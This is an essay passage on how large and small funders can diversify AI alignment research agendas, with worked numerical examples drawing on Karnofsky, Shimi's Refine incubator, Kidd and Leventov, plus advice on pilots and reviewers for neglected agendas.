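A funder that controls most of the money also has to decide how far to trust its own best guess. Under *worldview diversification*, a funder puts substantial money behind each outlook it finds highly plausible, not just its favorite. In *Worldview Diversification*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) did this. He was comparing causes as different as farm animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, but much of his argument also applies to alignment agendas.

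It rests on two conditions: the funder is very unsure which outlook is right, and each outlook has strongly diminishing returns. Karnofsky's guess for some causes was that ten times the money would do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten outlooks, and a unit of money does 1 unit of good on nine of them and 5 on the best. With ten units of money, a funder can achieve

- 9 × 1 + 5 = 14 by giving one unit to each outlook
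- 2 × 5 = 10 by giving everything to the best one.

Spreading the money achieves more even though one outlook is five times as good as the others. If the best outlook is k times as good as the others, spreading gives 9 + k and concentrating gives 2k, so concentrating achieves more once k is above nine. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one outlook is orders of magnitude better than the rest. Like Greaves and colleagues, he doesn't treat the risk of achieving nothing as a reason to diversify, because a charity that backs the wrong cause suffers no special penalty like an investor's bankruptcy.

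In his other main argument, people with different values make a deal before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will give some to everybody's cause. In the example, the deal halves what the rich person's own cause achieves, but everyone else's cause gets something instead of nothing. This seems less relevant to alignment, where researchers mostly disagree about facts. His point about keeping options open is more relevant, because a funder that already has staff who understand five agendas can move money quickly if its favorite fails.

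Coefficient still defends using the approach to choose among causes. Within AI, one of its teams plans for transformative AI to arrive in the next few years, while its other teams hedge across a range of dates.

A small funder has little reason to copy this. A funder with $3 million won't reach diminishing returns on most agendas, and splitting the money ten ways may leave every recipient below minimum scale. It would usually do better to fund work in one or two areas that the large funders have left out.

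### Can anyone manufacture variety?

All these tools depend on someone having an unusual idea to fund. In 2022 Adam Shimi, a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, tried to produce people with such ideas. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that no existing approach looked sufficient and that the field needed far more approaches. Shimi thought mentorship was part of the problem, because newcomers who learn alignment from an established researcher also absorb that person's way of seeing it.

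His incubator, Refine, therefore used a generalist mentor who was not promoting an agenda of his own. Five participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and the nature of the alignment problem, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism and trying again. The aim was for them to leave with agendas radically different from existing ones.

According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), none of the program's five participants was pursuing a radically different research bet. Two were pursuing bets of their own, one was still developing a bet, one had moved toward field-building, and one wanted to learn more first. Shimi, who ran the program, thought that he had advertised in places where people were rather alike, and that he should have selected harder for people ready to work independently. All five participants would highly recommend the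 program, but he did not run it again.

Five people are too few to show that incubators can't work. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, a group of five would still produce none about a third of the time. Shimi's doubts about his goal are more troubling, because he came to suspect that creating new researchers was a way of leaving somebody else to answer the hard question of what would solve alignment.

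Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, also wanted more agendas but disagreed about mentors. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argues that with little time left, the field should work on more approaches in parallel and choose agendas with "decorrelated failure modes," meaning they would fail for different reasons. In his view, the scarce resource is research leads, people who can take responsibility for an agenda and adapt it when AI changes. He thinks good mentors help produce them, provided newcomers learn a mentor's way of thinking without deferring to it. He notes that some MATS participants have published useful criticism of their mentors' agendas.

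If Kidd is right about research leads, money alone will buy less variety than funders hope, because a new organization that pays well may hire leads away from smaller agendas. Coefficient Giving also reports having more promising projects than people to do them. It has responded partly by looking outside the field, for instance with $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Looking outside the field at least avoids Refine's problem of recruiting from a single crowd.

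Roman Leventov thinks the search for new frameworks is mostly a mistake. In *For alignment, we should simultaneously use multiple theories*, he argues that human values are too complex for any one mathematical theory, so nobody should expect a brilliant newcomer to find the theory that solves alignment. Several imperfect theories could together cover most of what matters. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, one theory captures 90% of human values, a second brings the total to 95%, and a third brings it to 97%. He would back at most five to seven existing theories, chosen for their scientific soundness, their adoption by established laboratories or researchers, and how easily engineers could build them into software.

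Leventov therefore agrees with Kidd about having a portfolio, and disagrees with Shimi about what should go into it. Much depends on his claim that existing theories are very unlikely to share a blind spot. Suppose the field has five established approaches, each with a 30% chance of failing for reasons of its own, and one success is enough. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that they share a mistaken assumption, in which case they all fail. The chance that everything fails is then

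0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3^5 = 20.2%.

Funding a sixth established approach that shares the others' assumption would lower the chance that every approach fails by 0.14 percentage points. Funding an unconventional new approach that doesn't share it would lower that chance by one point, even if the new approach had only a 5% chance of working. If the chance that the shared assumption is wrong is below about 3%, the sixth established approach is the better choice.

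It is hard to be as confident as Leventov that this chance is tiny, because Dung and Mai found that standard training techniques share many weaknesses. However, Leventov wrote mainly about theories of human values, which may be more varied than training techniques. He is also right that isolated frameworks have a drawback, because researchers who each use a private vocabulary can't build on each other's work.

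### Neglected or just bad?

An agenda may have few people working on it because nobody has looked at it properly, or because many people looked and found good reasons to leave. A funder who supports agendas just because few people work on them will mostly fund ones that people had good reasons to leave.

It helps funders to ask people who know a small agenda why they don't work on it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the tests that led it to cut back on sparse autoencoders, so a funder can check whether the same objections apply to a new proposal. If people stay away because the work is hard to publish, or because they have never read about it, the agenda's small size is much weaker evidence against it. It is worth talking longer with someone who tried the work for six months and ran out of money.

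Impartial reviewers can also be hard to find for a tiny agenda, because the only experts may be its supporters, while everyone else works on a rival. Shimi recruited five established researchers with quite different agendas to judge what Refine's participants produced. A funder could do the same and ask each reviewer to name a result that would change their mind, which is more useful than a score from someone already set against the idea.

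When opinion can't settle the matter, a funder can pay for a short pilot first. Suppose one in ten obscure agendas is good and a full attempt costs $5 million. A funder with $50 million can pay for ten full attempts and will back one good agenda on average. Now suppose 70% of good agendas and 20% of bad ones would pass a $100,000 pilot. The same budget pays for about 37 pilots and full attempts at the nine or so agendas that pass, of which 2.6 will be good on average. About seven in ten of the agendas that pass will still be bad.

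A funder using the pilot also rejects 30% of the good agendas, and these will tend to be the slow, difficult ones that Wentworth fears the field already discards. The funder can partly correct for this by judging theoretical pilots on whether the researcher understands the problem better, rather than on whether they wrote a paper.

Funders could also learn from the proposals they reject. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, and some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere. If a foundation checked on them after three years, it would learn which kinds of work it tends to underrate. If it also published how many applications it receives and accepts for each agenda, smaller funders and newcomers could see the same gaps.
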